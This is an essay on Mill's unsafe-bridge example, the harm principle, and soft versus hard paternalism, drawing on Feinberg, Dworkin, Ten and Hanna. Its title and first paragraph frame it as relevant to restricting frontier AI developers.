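# Mill's unsafe-bridge example and restrictions on frontier AI

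## Mill's unsafe-bridge passage and its place in On Liberty

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), describes a person about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, anyone who sees him may seize him and turn him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. The example fills two sentences of the essay's last chapter, and philosophers still use it to argue about whether one person may force another to be safe.

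Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and a developer is a company that builds and trains them. A government that believed a developer was heading for disaster might ask whether it could stop the company for the reason Mill gives for stopping the traveller. Both cases involve somebody heading into a danger that others can see, but the traveller is the only person on the bridge. A developer's work can endanger people who never agreed to the risk, and Mill handles that kind of danger under a different rule.

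### The harm principle and the two maxims

Mill (1806–1873) was a philosopher, an economist and, for most of his working life, an official of the East India Company. He wrote the essay between 1854 and 1858. In a letter of January 1855, he told his wife Harriet that nearly all the schemes of social reformers were "really liberticide" (quoted in C. L. Ten, *Mill's On Liberty*, 2008). He feared the pressure of public opinion at least as much as he feared the law.

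Against both he set a single rule, which later writers call the harm principle. Society may use power over a competent adult against his will only "to prevent harm to others". Mill adds at once that the man's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Other people may reason with him, plead with him or try to persuade him. They may not compel him, and the moral coercion of public opinion counts as compulsion along with legal penalties. The rule covers only people "in the maturity of their faculties", so children fall outside it. (So do the societies that Mill calls "backward", a piece of colonial thinking that has no bearing on the bridge.)

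The harm principle rules out paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice, against his will, for his own good. Mill never used the word, as Szerletics points out in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity*, though in chapter V he writes scornfully of "what is called paternal, government". The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, defines it as one party limiting another's liberty or autonomy, without the other's consent, and only because it believes the other will be better off. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets is paternalistic if legislators passed it for the riders' sake, but not if they passed it to reduce the burden on hospitals.

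Chapter V opens by restating the harm principle as two maxims. The first is that a person is not accountable to society for actions that "concern the interests of no person but himself". Others may only advise, instruct, persuade or avoid him. The second is that he is accountable for actions that damage the interests of others, and society may punish him by law or by opinion if it thinks its protection requires that. Mill then warns that although only "damage, or probability of damage" to others can justify interference, it does not always do so. For example, a candidate who wins a competitive examination hurts the losers, but nobody should stop him.

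By including the word "probability", Mill allows that a risk of harm to other people can be enough to justify society's interference. In the bridge example, he treats risk very differently because it falls on the person who takes it.

### Crime and accident

Mill calls the cases in chapter V "specimens of application", meant to clarify the limits of the two maxims. The bridge example appears in his discussion of poison. Mill thinks trade in general falls under the second maxim, since anyone who sells to the public affects other people. But a ban on selling poison also restricts the buyer, who may want it for something harmless. This leads him to ask what the proper limits of police power are, and when liberty "may legitimately be invaded for the prevention of crime, or of accident".

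Mill first considers crime. Governments may take precautions before a crime happens, and a bystander who sees somebody "evidently preparing to commit a crime" may step in before it is committed. However, Mill thinks prevention is far easier to abuse than punishment, because almost any freedom a person has could make some offence easier to commit. If people only ever used poison for murder, the state could ban its manufacture. But people also use it for innocent purposes, and a ban would affect those buyers too.

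Mill then turns from crime to accidents and introduces the bridge example. Stopping a poisoner protects the victim, but holding back the traveller protects only the traveller, since the example puts no one else in danger. The second maxim therefore doesn't apply, and any justification for seizing him has to be consistent with the first. That is awkward, because the first maxim allows advice and persuasion but not physical force.

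### The two sentences, clause by clause

Mill's example is a bridge "which had been ascertained to be unsafe", so someone has checked it, and a rumour or general nervousness about bridges would not be enough. It is less clear what the check has established. In ordinary English an unsafe bridge is one that may give way, and engineers close such bridges long before collapse is certain. Riley (1998), in *Mill on Liberty*, a commentary that follows the essay paragraph by paragraph, takes Mill to mean that the attempt to cross will certainly end in an accident. This is probably right, since Mill's next sentence turns to cases where "there is not a certainty, but only a danger of mischief" and treats them differently. However, Mill blurs the distinction by also speaking of the man's "danger" in the first sentence.

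The person who steps in may be "a public officer or any one else", so the power is not limited to the state. Mill has just said that private persons, too, may step in to prevent a crime. At the bridge, they may use force only if "there were no time to warn him". In an earlier book, Ten (1980) points out that this assumes the traveller does not know the bridge is unsafe. Otherwise a warning would be pointless. Lack of time is presumably not the only reason a warning can fail. In Dworkin's retelling in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, the traveller speaks only Japanese.

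The bystander may then "seize him and turn him back". Mill openly permits bodily force here, but he doesn't say how long the hold may last. Ten calls the restriction temporary. This fits Mill's condition that there is no time to warn the man, because once he is back on the bank there is plenty of time to tell him.

Mill then makes the boldest claim in the passage, that all this can happen "without any real infringement of his liberty". He could have conceded that the seizure infringes the man's liberty a little and saves his life, and most readers would have accepted the exchange. But that would have meant weighing a man's liberty against his own good, which the harm principle forbids. So Mill denies that there is any loss of liberty to weigh. If he is right, the seizure does not meet the first of Dworkin's three conditions for paternalism. His claim depends heavily on the word "real", since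 in the plainest sense the man was going forward and somebody stopped him.

The reason takes one line. Liberty "consists in doing what one desires", and the traveller "does not desire to fall into the river". Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. To have liberty is to be able to do what one desires.
2. The traveller does not desire to fall into the river.
3. If he steps onto this bridge, he will fall into the river.
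4. So whoever keeps him off the bridge keeps him from nothing that he desires.

Mill leaves the third step unstated, and it is the one that requires certainty. The traveller wants to reach the far bank, but this bridge cannot take him there. If the collapse were only likely, the argument would fail, because he would have some chance of getting across, and a bystander who stopped him might be denying him a chance he would want despite the risk. The second step is a good guess about a stranger, but it can be wrong, and Riley remarks that Mill makes no allowance for a traveller who does wish to plunge into the river.

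The definition of liberty in the first step is also rather thin. In chapter I, Mill had described freedom as "pursuing our own good in our own way", which leaves more room for people who choose badly. If liberty is only getting what one desires, and outsiders may infer a person's desires from the worst thing that could happen to him, they could justify a great deal of meddling. They could, for example, stop a climber from going up a mountain because he does not desire to fall off it.

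The second sentence, which begins with "Nevertheless", rules out that use of the example. Where there is a danger but no certainty, Mill holds that nobody else can judge "the sufficiency of the motive which may prompt him to incur the risk". This new reason concerns who may judge whether the risk is worth taking, and it no longer depends on the traveller's not wanting to fall into the river. Suppose the bridge has a one in twenty chance of giving way. An engineer on the bank may know that figure better than the traveller does, but whether the crossing is worth the risk depends on the traveller's reason for making it. A man whose child is ill on the other side will answer differently from a man out for a stroll.

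So when a bridge is only risky, the traveller "ought, I conceive, to be only warned of the danger". This rule follows from the first maxim, since a warning is a kind of instruction, which the maxim already allows. The difficulty about force therefore does not arise. Seizing the traveller is the exception, and it rests entirely on the argument about what he desires.

Mill then makes exceptions for a traveller who is a child, or delirious, or in a state of "excitement or absorption incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty". Others may hold such a person back even from a bridge that would probably bear his weight. Mill had already excluded children from the harm principle, but the other exceptions also cover ordinary adults who are briefly unable to reflect, such as a man in a panic or one too deep in thought to notice a shout. "Full use" is a demanding standard if taken strictly,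 and an official keen to stop people could find excitement in almost anybody. Mill offers no safeguard against this beyond the wording itself. He then returns to poisons and applies the same reasoning to labels on the bottle.

### What Mill settles and what he leaves open

If the traveller is an adult in his right mind, three facts determine what a bystander may do: whether the fall is certain, whether the traveller knows about the danger, and whether there is time to warn him. If he already knows, the time doesn't matter, so there are six cases.

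| Is the fall certain? | Does the traveller know? | Is there time to warn him? | What may a bystander do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Seize him and turn him back |
| Yes | No | Yes | Warn him, without force |
| Yes | Yes | Makes no difference | **Open** |
| No | No | Yes | Warn him, without force |
| No | No | No | **Open** |
| No | Yes | Makes no difference | Let him cross |

Mill states outright that a bystander may seize a traveller who is unaware of the danger and will certainly fall, but may only warn one who faces a mere risk. The other two settled answers follow closely. Mill allows the seizure only when there is no time for a warning, so a bystander who has time to shout must do that instead. And a traveller who knows that the bridge is risky already knows what a warning would tell him.

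Mill's passage is much harder to apply to the informed traveller who faces certain death. The second step of the argument for seizing him no longer holds, because he knows what will happen and keeps walking, so nobody can simply assume that he does not want it. But Mill's rule against force does not protect him either, since it covers only cases without certainty. The harm principle helps somewhat, because if his death harms no one else, his own good is not a sufficient warrant for stopping him. The natural conclusion is that he may go on.

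Mill never draws that conclusion. The University of Utah's *John Stuart Mill*, a page in an archive on the ethics of suicide, calls it remarkable that he did not discuss the subject, given that a close friend died by suicide in 1830 and one of his brothers in 1853. The page also cites a passage that suggests the opposite conclusion. Mill denies that a person may sell himself into slavery, because the principle of freedom cannot require him to be "free not to be free". Death also ends a person's freedom, but we don't know whether Mill would have extended the argument to suicide. Interpreters disagree, and Riley leaves a warned traveller free to cross only as long as self-injury is not certain.

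In the other open case, the traveller does not know about the danger, the fall is uncertain and there is no time to warn him. This case is the more practical one, because a bridge that inspectors have condemned would often hold one more walker. Read literally, Mill's second sentence entitles the traveller only to a warning, so if nobody can warn him, he walks on in ignorance. That is hard to accept. The reason for not stopping him was that only he can judge whether his motive justifies the risk, and he cannot judge a risk he does not know about. But the argument for seizing him does not apply either, since he might choose to cross if he knew the odds.

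Holding the man just long enough to warn him seems sensible, and Riley takes Mill to permit it, though Mill does not say so himself. Mill also does not say how likely the collapse would have to be before anyone could seize a stranger, and a chance of one in two is very different from one in a thousand.

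## When a risk is a person's own

In all six cases the traveller is the only person who can get hurt, so it makes sense to ask only what he knows and wants. If a second person is on the bridge or under it, the risk may no longer be his alone to take. Mill uses the term "self-regarding" for conduct that concerns only the person himself. Ten points out that Mill never uses the matching term "other-regarding". His commentators do, and the line between the two has been in dispute ever since.

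### Mill's definition

In chapter I, Mill describes a sphere of life in which society has at most an indirect interest. It includes whatever a person does that affects only himself, or that affects others "only with their free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation". By "only himself" he means "directly, and in the first instance", since he accepts that anything that affects a man may affect others through him. If the traveller breaks his leg, his employer loses a week's work, but only as a result of the traveller's injury.

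Mill does not explain the three adjectives, but he requires people who join together for some purpose to be "of full age, and not forced or deceived", and in chapter IV he adds that they need "the ordinary amount of understanding". A child's agreement therefore doesn't count, and neither does agreement obtained by threats or lies. It is less clear whether agreement counts when a person is ignorant of the risk but nobody has lied to him. Read strictly, "undeceived" might include him. But Mill's own argument about the bridge suggests that his agreement doesn't count, because a companion who believes the bridge is sound hasn't agreed to fall when he agrees to cross it.

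In Chapter IV, Mill also takes conduct out of the self-regarding class when it leads a person to violate "a distinct and assignable obligation", meaning a particular duty to a particular person. For example, a man may spend so recklessly that he cannot pay his debts or support his family. Society may punish him for failing his family and creditors, but not for the extravagance, since he would be just as culpable if he had put their money into the most prudent investment. Likewise, Mill would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, but nobody simply for being drunk.

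Mill holds that a "definite risk of damage" to an individual or to the public takes a case out of "the province of liberty." Since he includes the public, the victims need not be identifiable in advance. He contrasts such risks with "merely contingent" injury, which breaks no specific duty and does no perceptible hurt to any identifiable person except the agent. He thinks society can bear such injury for the sake of freedom.

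Applied to danger, these passages distinguish two kinds of risk. A self-regarding risk falls on the person who takes it, or on others who have freely and knowingly agreed to share it. An other-regarding risk falls on people who have not agreed to it, because of someone else's conduct. A non-consenting third party is someone who neither chose the activity nor agreed to bear its dangers.

Mill leaves self-regarding matters to the individual because the decision should rest "with those who are to abide the consequences", and because even the most ordinary person knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Both reasons apply to the lone traveller, but neither supports leaving the decision to a man whose crossing endangers strangers, since the strangers will also have to abide the consequences and he has no special knowledge of what their lives are worth to them.

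### Stephen's objection

The jurist James Fitzjames Stephen thought that this sphere contained almost nothing of importance. In *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), he wrote that by far the most important conduct "regards both ourselves and others" (quoted by Szerletics). Gray's survey of the scholarship, *Mill* (1979), quotes a blunter version, in which Stephen compares Mill's distinction to separating acts that happen in time from "acts which happen in space". Every act happens in both, he argues, just as every act affects, or may affect, both the person who does it and other people.

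Even the case of the lone traveller seems to support Stephen. If he drowns, his wife loses a husband, his creditors may lose their money, somebody has to search the river, and the people who watched him go in may have nightmares for years. If any effect on others were enough to make conduct other-regarding, society could consider stopping him however well he understood the danger. Counting hurt feelings would widen society's powers further. Ten cites the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff's remark that the mere presence of a Catholic may pain a devout Calvinist as much as a blow to the face.

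Mill had raised much the same objection to his own view fourteen years earlier. His imagined critic argues that "no person is an entirely isolated being" and that serious harm to oneself always reaches at least one's near connections. Mill admits that such harm may affect them through both their sympathies and their interests. Ten concludes that many of Mill's critics were wrong to think he meant by self-regarding conduct conduct that has no effect on unwilling people. Stephen therefore refutes a definition that Mill did not hold. But Mill still has to explain which effects matter. His disciple John Morley proposed to leave out the remote ones. Ten replies that this is not enough, because disgust is immediate, felt as soon as a person sees or learns of what he loathes.

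### Interests and reasons

J. C. Rees gave the best-known answer in a 1960 paper, "A Re-reading of Mill on Liberty". He distinguished conduct that merely affects other people from conduct that affects their interests. Almost anything may affect an unusually sensitive person, but whether an act affects his interests depends on standards that do not vary with his sensitivity. Rees had good textual evidence. The first of Mill's two maxims concerns actions that affect no one else's interests, and in chapter IV Mill speaks of "certain interests" that society ought to treat as rights. On this reading, a man on a rotten bridge may upset a passer-by without damaging any interest of hers, but a woman in a boat below has an interest in not being hit if the bridge collapses.

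It is hard to say who decides what a person's interests are. Rees held that interests "depend for their existence on social recognition". Gray imagines a committed puritan who claims an interest in the moral environment in which his children grow up. On Rees's view, if enough of his neighbours recognise that interest, the state may restrict the libertines who threaten it. The philosopher Richard Wollheim objected that Rees had made the harm principle conservative and different in every society. Mill can hardly have intended this, given how much he feared majority opinion.

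Later writers tried to repair the test. Ted Honderich replaced the interests that society recognises with those that people ought to have according to the principle of utility, which judges conduct by its contribution to happiness. Ten observes that this builds the principle of utility into the rule about liberty, so Mill might as well have applied that principle directly. D. G. Brown took interests in a plain, prudential sense, as what is good for a person regardless of what others think. Gray finds this persuasive, and adds that in *Utilitarianism* Mill treats security as the interest people can least do without. Brown's version of the test is probably the best, although it settles the clear cases better than the marginal ones.

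Ten's more basic doubt is that Mill himself doesn't observe the distinction, but moves freely between what "affects" others, what "concerns" them and what touches their "interests". Ten therefore stops looking for a separate area of conduct and looks at the reasons people give for interfering. At the end of the chapter, which is online as the Victorian Web's *The Traditional Interpretation*, he supposes for the sake of argument that every action affects unwilling people in some way. He argues that Mill's defence of liberty survives because it rules out certain reasons for interfering, not certain kinds of interference. For example, the majority's belief that pornography is immoral is no ground for banning it, but good evidence that it causes crime would be relevant.

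On Ten's view, a bystander who stops the traveller needs the right kind of reason. The danger that the bridge will fall on boats below qualifies. The bystander's own distress at watching does not, and neither does the traveller's own good if he is competent and knows the danger. This answers Stephen better than Rees's test does, because it works even if no act is purely self-regarding.

It leaves a gap, however, because a determined official could object to almost any risk for a reason that is neither disgust nor concern for the traveller, such as "His children will go hungry." Mill recognised this problem and wrote that if society must punish adults for neglecting themselves, he would rather it did so openly for their own sake than "under pretence" of protecting the benefits they might have brought to others. His requirement of a specific duty or a definite risk excludes the vaguer reasons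 of this sort, but not the hungry children, to whom the traveller has an obvious duty. He also never says how probable a harm must be before the risk of it is definite.

These disputes matter most for offence, grief and lost money. Drowning is a harm on every reading, so in the bridge example it is usually enough to know who might drown and what they have agreed to.

### Other people on the bridge

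Mill describes only the lone traveller. In chapter V, he justifies seizing the traveller on the grounds that the traveller does not desire to fall into the river. The other five cases below change who is in danger or what they have agreed to.

| Case | Who is in danger? | Have they agreed to the danger? | Does Mill's reason for the seizure apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone traveller who does not know | The traveller | No, but nobody else has to | Yes |
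| A parent carrying a child, who does not know | Both | The parent has not, and the child cannot | To the parent, but it is not the only reason |
| A guide with informed adult clients | All of them | Yes | No, since they know and still wish to cross |
| A guide who hides the danger | The clients, and the guide if he crosses too | The guide has, the clients have not | To the clients, but not to the guide |
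| A carter whose cart would fall on boats | The people in the boats, and perhaps the carter | The people in the boats have not | Not as a reason for protecting the boats |
| A traveller whose rescue is dangerous | The traveller, then the rescuers | The rescuers may or may not have | To the traveller, but not to the rescuers |

The differences come out most clearly if somebody has time to shout a warning and the bridge is only likely to collapse, with a chance of, say, one in twenty. A lone traveller who hears this may walk on, because nobody else can judge whether his motive is good enough. The same goes for a guide and clients who all know the odds. Mill derives their freedom to act together from each person's freedom to act alone, as long as the purpose involves no harm to others. Each client has to agree for himself, though, and to this particular danger. A man who signed up for a walk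 in the hills has not agreed to a condemned bridge, and nine willing clients cannot consent for a tenth. (Whether a whole population could take a risk jointly is a much harder matter.)

Before the warning, Mill's argument covers a parent carrying a child just as it covers a man alone, since the parent does not want either of them to fall. Once he knows the odds, he can accept them for himself but not for the child. Mill says others must protect children "against their own actions as well as against external injury". The parent also has a distinct and assignable obligation to the child, which his own wish to cross does not cancel. If the child is very ill and the only doctor lives on the far side, crossing may well be right for the child's sake, but a bystander may question the parent's judgement in a way that he could not question a lone traveller's.

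Suppose a guide hides the danger from clients who have agreed to cross, perhaps in writing. Their agreement does not count because he deceived them. If the bridge is certain to fall, a bystander can pull them back for the same reason Mill gives for stopping the lone traveller, which is that they do not want to fall into the river. The bystander needs a different reason to restrain the guide, who knows exactly what he is doing. Mill provides one when he lists "falsehood or duplicity" among the acts that injure others, and in grave cases he would allow punishment for it. If somebody tells the clients the truth and they still want to take the risk, only the objection to the guide's deception remains.

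The carter may be as ignorant as the traveller and as unwilling to fall. But if he can jump clear, or is pushing the cart from solid ground, he will not fall, and Mill's point about desire gives no reason to stop him. The harm principle does, because the people below still need protection. Certainty matters much less here, since Mill's second maxim covers even the probability of damage to others. A one-in-twenty chance that leaves a lone traveller free to go on can therefore be a reason to stop the carter, however urgent his business is. This holds even if the boat crews know about the bridge, since they may have no other way down the river, and knowing about a danger is different from agreeing to it.

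The rescuers are the hardest case. Suppose the traveller falls and two people on the bank go in after him. If they see the danger and dive in freely, they have accepted it, much as the guide's clients did. But Mill includes saving a life among the acts that society may compel, at least where it is obviously a person's duty. He doesn't say how dangerous such a duty can be. If the law would punish the two for staying on the bank, their consent is hard to call free. A lifeboat crew falls in between, since its members willingly took on dangerous work but did not choose this rescue.

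It is also debatable whether the traveller causes the danger to his rescuers. A recent article, *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, distinguishes two readings of the harm principle. On Brown's reading, society may restrict only conduct that causes harm to others. On the philosopher David Lyons's, it may restrict any conduct if doing so prevents harm. The rescuers choose to jump in, so on a narrow version of Brown's reading the traveller's crossing does not harm them. On Lyons's reading, society may stop him because that would keep the rescuers out of the water. The article argues that Mill did not confine interference to the immediate cause of a harm, and cites an 1868 letter in which he wants the law to be harsher on people who receive stolen goods. If that is right, the rescuers' decision to jump does not by itself excuse the traveller. But if every possible rescue counted against the person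 taking the risk, climbing and sailing would become other-regarding too, and Stephen would have been largely right. The likelihood and size of the danger to the rescuers must therefore matter.

### Two conditions

For the traveller's own wish not to fall to be the whole case for seizing him, two conditions must hold:

1. The person who chooses to cross bears the danger.
2. Nobody else bears a significant part of it without consent.

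A carter who can jump clear meets neither condition. If he stays on the cart and would drown along with the people in the boats, he meets the first but not the second. His willingness to risk his own life may show that he is sincere, but it doesn't give him the right to risk theirs.

The second condition includes the word "significant" because Stephen was right that almost every act affects other people. A one-in-twenty chance of killing a boat's crew plainly makes crossing the bridge a public matter, but a one-in-a-million chance that a loose plank will hit a boat should not. Mill gives no figure for the threshold, which presumably depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is.

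## Why stopping the traveller counts as soft paternalism

Mill's lone traveller meets both conditions, so the case for seizing him has to rest on what is good for him or on what he wants. Mill argued that the man loses no liberty, because he does not desire to fall into the river. Most philosophers now argue instead that the man does not know what he is choosing, so his choice to cross is not fully voluntary. Both explanations justify seizing the man Mill describes, but they lead to different conclusions about travellers who differ from him only slightly.

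### Desire and voluntariness

A choice is voluntary, in the sense used here, if the person makes it with the relevant knowledge, with sound judgement and without coercion. The traveller has sound judgement and nobody is forcing him, but he does not know that the bridge is unsafe, and knowing would change his mind. On the voluntariness explanation, a bystander may hold him because he lacks this knowledge, and only until he can choose knowingly. In the bridge passage, Mill does not ask whether the man's choice is voluntary or informed. The only reason he gives for allowing force is what the man desires.

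The voluntariness explanation still has good support in the text. Mill's bystander must shout first whenever there is time. That rule is hard to explain if seizing the man takes away nothing he desires, but it makes sense if the trouble is his ignorance, because a shout cures ignorance with less interference than a tackle. The exceptions for people who are children, delirious or too excited to reflect also support this explanation. A delirious man may badly want to cross, and his fall may be far from certain, so the argument about desire does not apply to him. But like the ignorant traveller, he is choosing in a defective way.

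Mill also hints at why voluntariness should matter when he discusses people who sell themselves into slavery. In a passage that Dworkin's early essay *Paternalism* quotes, Mill writes that a person's "voluntary choice is evidence" that he finds what he chooses desirable, or at least endurable. An ignorant choice is poor evidence of that. A man who steps onto a bridge he believes is sound shows that he wants to reach the far bank, but not what he would risk to get there. The two explanations are therefore more closely related than they seem, since the man's ignorance is why his steps don't reveal his desires.

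However, Mill's insistence on certainty counts against the voluntariness explanation. A man can be just as ignorant of a one-in-twenty danger as of a sure collapse, so if ignorance alone justified force, Mill would have had no reason to treat the two differently. The argument about desire does need certainty. Neither explanation fits every clause of Mill's passage. The voluntariness explanation probably captures more of what he intended, but it leaves out his explicit condition that the danger be certain.

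The soft-paternalist reading also settles one of the cases Mill left open, in which the traveller doesn't know about the danger, the fall is uncertain and there is no time to warn him. If the aim is to let the traveller choose knowingly, a bystander may grab him, tell him about the danger and then let him go.

### Feinberg, Dworkin and Ten

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the voluntariness explanation its standard form. In *Legal Paternalism* (1971), he held that the state may prevent self-regarding harmful conduct only if the conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or if the state must step in temporarily to find out whether it is voluntary. He first called this weak paternalism and later, in *Harm to Self* (1986), soft paternalism. Hard paternalism is the view that others may sometimes stop even a competent, informed adult from harming himself.

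Stopping the traveller is paternalism in the ordinary sense of the word, because the bystander overrides what the man is visibly trying to do, without asking him, for his own good. It is soft paternalism because the man does not know the bridge is unsafe. On Mill's own explanation, though, the seizure is not paternalism. Feinberg was never happy with the term "soft paternalism" because he thought that stopping a non-voluntary act hardly counts as paternalism, and he preferred to call himself a soft antipaternalist.

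Feinberg defends the rule by arguing that a non-voluntary choice does not really belong to the person who makes it. The harm principle protects people from the choices of others, and non-voluntary choices, he writes, are "the genuine choices of no one at all". Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, lists what can make a choice non-voluntary on this view: coercion, a mistake about a material fact, an emotional state that hinders clear thinking, bad reasoning or carelessness. One example is a person who picks up white poison thinking it is table salt, and the traveller makes the same sort of mistake.

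Hardly any choice is free of all these faults, so Feinberg requires only that it be "voluntary enough". The standard rises with how great and how irreversible the harm would be. The stranger should let go as soon as the man tells him to if the man risks only getting wet, but may hold him longer and ask more questions if the fall would kill him.

In Dworkin's version of the example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traveller speaks only Japanese, so a bystander may be unable to warn him even with plenty of time. Dworkin's soft paternalist stops the man to find out whether he knows about the bridge, which is a different purpose from Mill's. If the man does know, and wants to end his life, Dworkin holds that a soft paternalist must let him proceed. Taken literally, this purpose would give no reason to stop a man whom the bystander already knows to be unaware of the danger. Dworkin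 presumably means to include telling him, because later in the entry he describes Feinberg's view as allowing people to provide information and point out faults in reasoning.

Ten asks what happens when the traveller is angry about being saved. In a part of his book that is online as the Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, he separates a person's decision from its consequences. Weak paternalism, his name for the soft kind, requires a fault in the decision as well as a harmful result. Strong paternalism requires only the harmful result. (Dworkin uses "weak" and "strong" for something else, namely whether others may correct only a person's means or also his ends.)

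Suppose the bystander pulls the man back and the man condemns him for it. Ten says the man's objection makes any further interference wrong, but not the seizure itself, as long as the bystander did not know beforehand that he would object. If the man explains that he knew about the planks and sets off again, the bridge is as dangerous as before. But the bystander has lost his reason for stopping him, because the justification depended on what the bystander could know, and he now knows more. Ten expects most people in the man's position to approve afterwards, but their approval is not what makes the seizure right.

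### The traveller who knows he will die

Mill left open the case of a traveller who knows that the bridge will certainly fall. His reason for stopping a traveller is that the traveller does not want to fall into the river, and that reason does not apply if the traveller wants to die.

But a man can know that something will kill him without wanting to die. Dworkin gives examples in his Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *Against Autonomy*, the philosopher Sarah Conly's defence of coercive paternalism. They include Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse life-saving blood transfusions and soldiers who throw themselves on bombs to save their comrades. Similarly, a pilgrim who has vowed never to turn back might come to a bridge that he knows will collapse. He does not desire to fall into the river, so a bystander who considered only that would seize him. Mill could reply that the pilgrim does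 desire to keep his vow, and that holding him would prevent it. This is a good reply, but it relies on what the man desires once he knows the facts, which brings the desire explanation very close to the voluntariness one.

Soft paternalists would check that the pilgrim understands his position and then let him go. Feinberg accepts this even for suicide. On his preferred reading of Mill, a person may end his life if he truly chooses to and does not directly affect the interests of others. In *Harm to Self* he calls a similar case the "litmus test for distinguishing the paternalist from the liberal".

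A bystander need not step aside as soon as a man says he knows about the planks, because knowledge is only one part of a voluntary choice. Ten counts grief and distress among the things that can impair a decision. Dworkin notes in his early essay that people usually decide on suicide when they are not thinking clearly or calmly. He argues that rational people, aware that fear and depression can pass, would agree in advance to an enforced waiting period. He imagines a board that would have to meet the person but could not refuse permission. A soft paternalist can accept such a delay as a way of finding out whether the choice is voluntary. A bystander who meets a man in despair therefore has good reason to hold on to him and get help.

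The table compares the three positions. In the last two rows, the traveller's judgement is sound.

| The traveller | Mill's argument about desire | Soft paternalism | Hard paternalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know, certain to fall, no time to warn | Seize him | Hold him until he can choose knowingly | Seize him |
| Does not know, may fall, no time to warn | Gives no reason for force | Hold him long enough to warn him | Hold him, and sometimes keep him back |
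| Knows, may fall | Gives no reason for force | Let him cross | Sometimes stop him |
| Knows, certain to fall, and accepts it | Gives no reason for force | Check, then let him cross | Sometimes stop him |

### What the traveller "really" wants

Mill's claim that the seizure involves no "real" infringement of liberty resembles the "real-will" theories of idealist philosophers, which have a bad reputation. Dworkin's early essay describes how these theories developed. A parent who overrules a child is betting that the child will later see the point. The idealists observed that adults, too, are often ignorant, irrational or unable to carry out their decisions. They concluded that anyone who interferes with such an adult is only doing what the adult would do if he were fully rational, and so is not opposing his will or reducing his freedom. Dworkin thinks Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas,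 sufficiently exposed the dangers of this reasoning in *Two Concepts of Liberty*. An official who may decide what people really want can force almost anything on them and tell them they are still free.

Mill can fairly defend stopping the traveller, because the traveller already wants not to fall and would say so if asked. Nobody has to imagine what a wiser version of him would want. The bystander's guess can also be tested quickly, since the traveller will either stop or go on once he hears that the bridge is unsafe. An inquisitor's claim that a heretic really wants to be saved is never tested in this way.

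Feinberg's version also prevents another form of the same abuse. Arneson explains that, in this version, only the quality of the choice when the person makes it matters. Young smokers may know that older smokers tend to regret having started, but this does not make the choice to smoke any less voluntary.

These defences do not work for people whom nobody can inform. Ten admits that we may never find out what young children or some mentally ill people would prefer, and that whoever takes charge of them may mould their values until they approve of how they were treated. His safeguard, taken from the philosopher John Rawls, is to ask what people would agree to if they did not know whether they would turn out to be children or adults without normal capacities. This should rule out the worst abuses, but it again relies on the wishes of imaginary people.

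The idea of correcting mistakes can also expand from mistakes about facts to mistakes about values. Dworkin borrows an example from Robert Nozick, in which a man jumps out of a window because he believes he will float upwards. Almost anyone would hold him back. Dworkin then considers a driver who knows the accident statistics but finds a seat belt too much trouble. After a bad crash, he too would admit he had been wrong, because the trouble would no longer seem so great. Dworkin concedes that people are "genuinely more reluctant" to accept interference over values, but he is inclined to call the driver irrational.

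Ten's objection is that people who argue this way usually exempt mountaineers because they admire mountaineering, and so measure the benefit of a risk by their own standards. Ten's argument is stronger, and Mill's rule about risky bridges supports it. A man who does not know that the planks are rotten is mistaken about a fact. If he knows and crosses anyway to save a short walk, others may think him a fool, but he has made no mistake that they could correct by telling him more.

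Dworkin sees no advantage in trying to "pass over the real nature of the interferences". In the bridge case, it is simpler to admit that the bystander briefly interferes with the man's liberty, and to justify this by the man's ignorance of the danger. Mill would have to give up his claim that this is no real infringement of liberty, but the bystander could still stop the man.

### The compulsory safety course

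The philosopher Jason Hanna thinks that this justification would allow more intervention than its supporters want. *In Our Best Interest* (2018) argues that there is "nothing distinctively objectionable about paternalism", and that serving a person's interests always counts in favour of an intervention. Hanna also argues that anti-paternalists who make an exception for ignorance cannot keep that exception narrow.

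According to Cohen's review of *In Our Best Interest*, Hanna argues that Feinberg's position on his own example of motorcycle helmets is unstable. Feinberg would let the state force motorcyclists to attend a safety course, but would then let them decide for themselves whether to wear helmets. Hanna points out that some riders will not want the course. If the state may impose it because it is good for them, then their wishes are not decisive and paternalism is not objectionable in itself. If their liberty includes deciding how much to learn before they choose, then the course is hard paternalism and Feinberg should oppose it.

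Cohen answers on behalf of people who care more about running their own lives than about doing well. A smoker may reasonably prefer to be free to smoke, even if she suffers for it. Cohen accepts that this view may leave prescription laws and many safety rules without a paternalistic justification. He suggests that soft paternalists may not have been anti-paternalist enough, in which case Feinberg should give up his approach.

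He could do so and still allow the seizure. The motorcyclist knows there is something to learn and declines to learn it, but the traveller doesn't know there is anything to learn, so a bystander who grabs him is not overriding a decision about how much to know. Hanna's dilemma returns only if the traveller shouts, "There's some danger, I can see that, but don't tell me." Mill would allow the bystander to tell him anyway, but it is harder to say whether the bystander may hold him while doing so. Feinberg's sliding scale suggests that the bystander may if the traveller would otherwise die, but probably not if the traveller would only get wet.

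Hanna also raises the case of people who are to blame for their own ignorance. Suppose there is a notice beside the bridge and the traveller did not bother to read it. If his ignorance still justifies force, it could also justify force against everyone who skips the label on a packet. If it does not, the bystander must let him drown because he was careless. The sensible answer is to seize the man and leave the shoppers alone, because seizing him takes a few seconds and may save his life. But anyone who gives that answer is weighing the burdens and benefits of intervening as well as asking whether the choice was voluntary, so Hanna's objection partly succeeds.

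### Degrees of voluntariness

Szerletics doubts that anyone can draw the line that soft paternalism requires. Voluntariness comes in degrees, so somebody has to set a threshold, and he thinks there is hardly an objective way to set one. Feinberg's threshold also varies with the size and risk of the harm. This is reasonable in practice, but it means that whether a choice counts as voluntary depends partly on its consequences.

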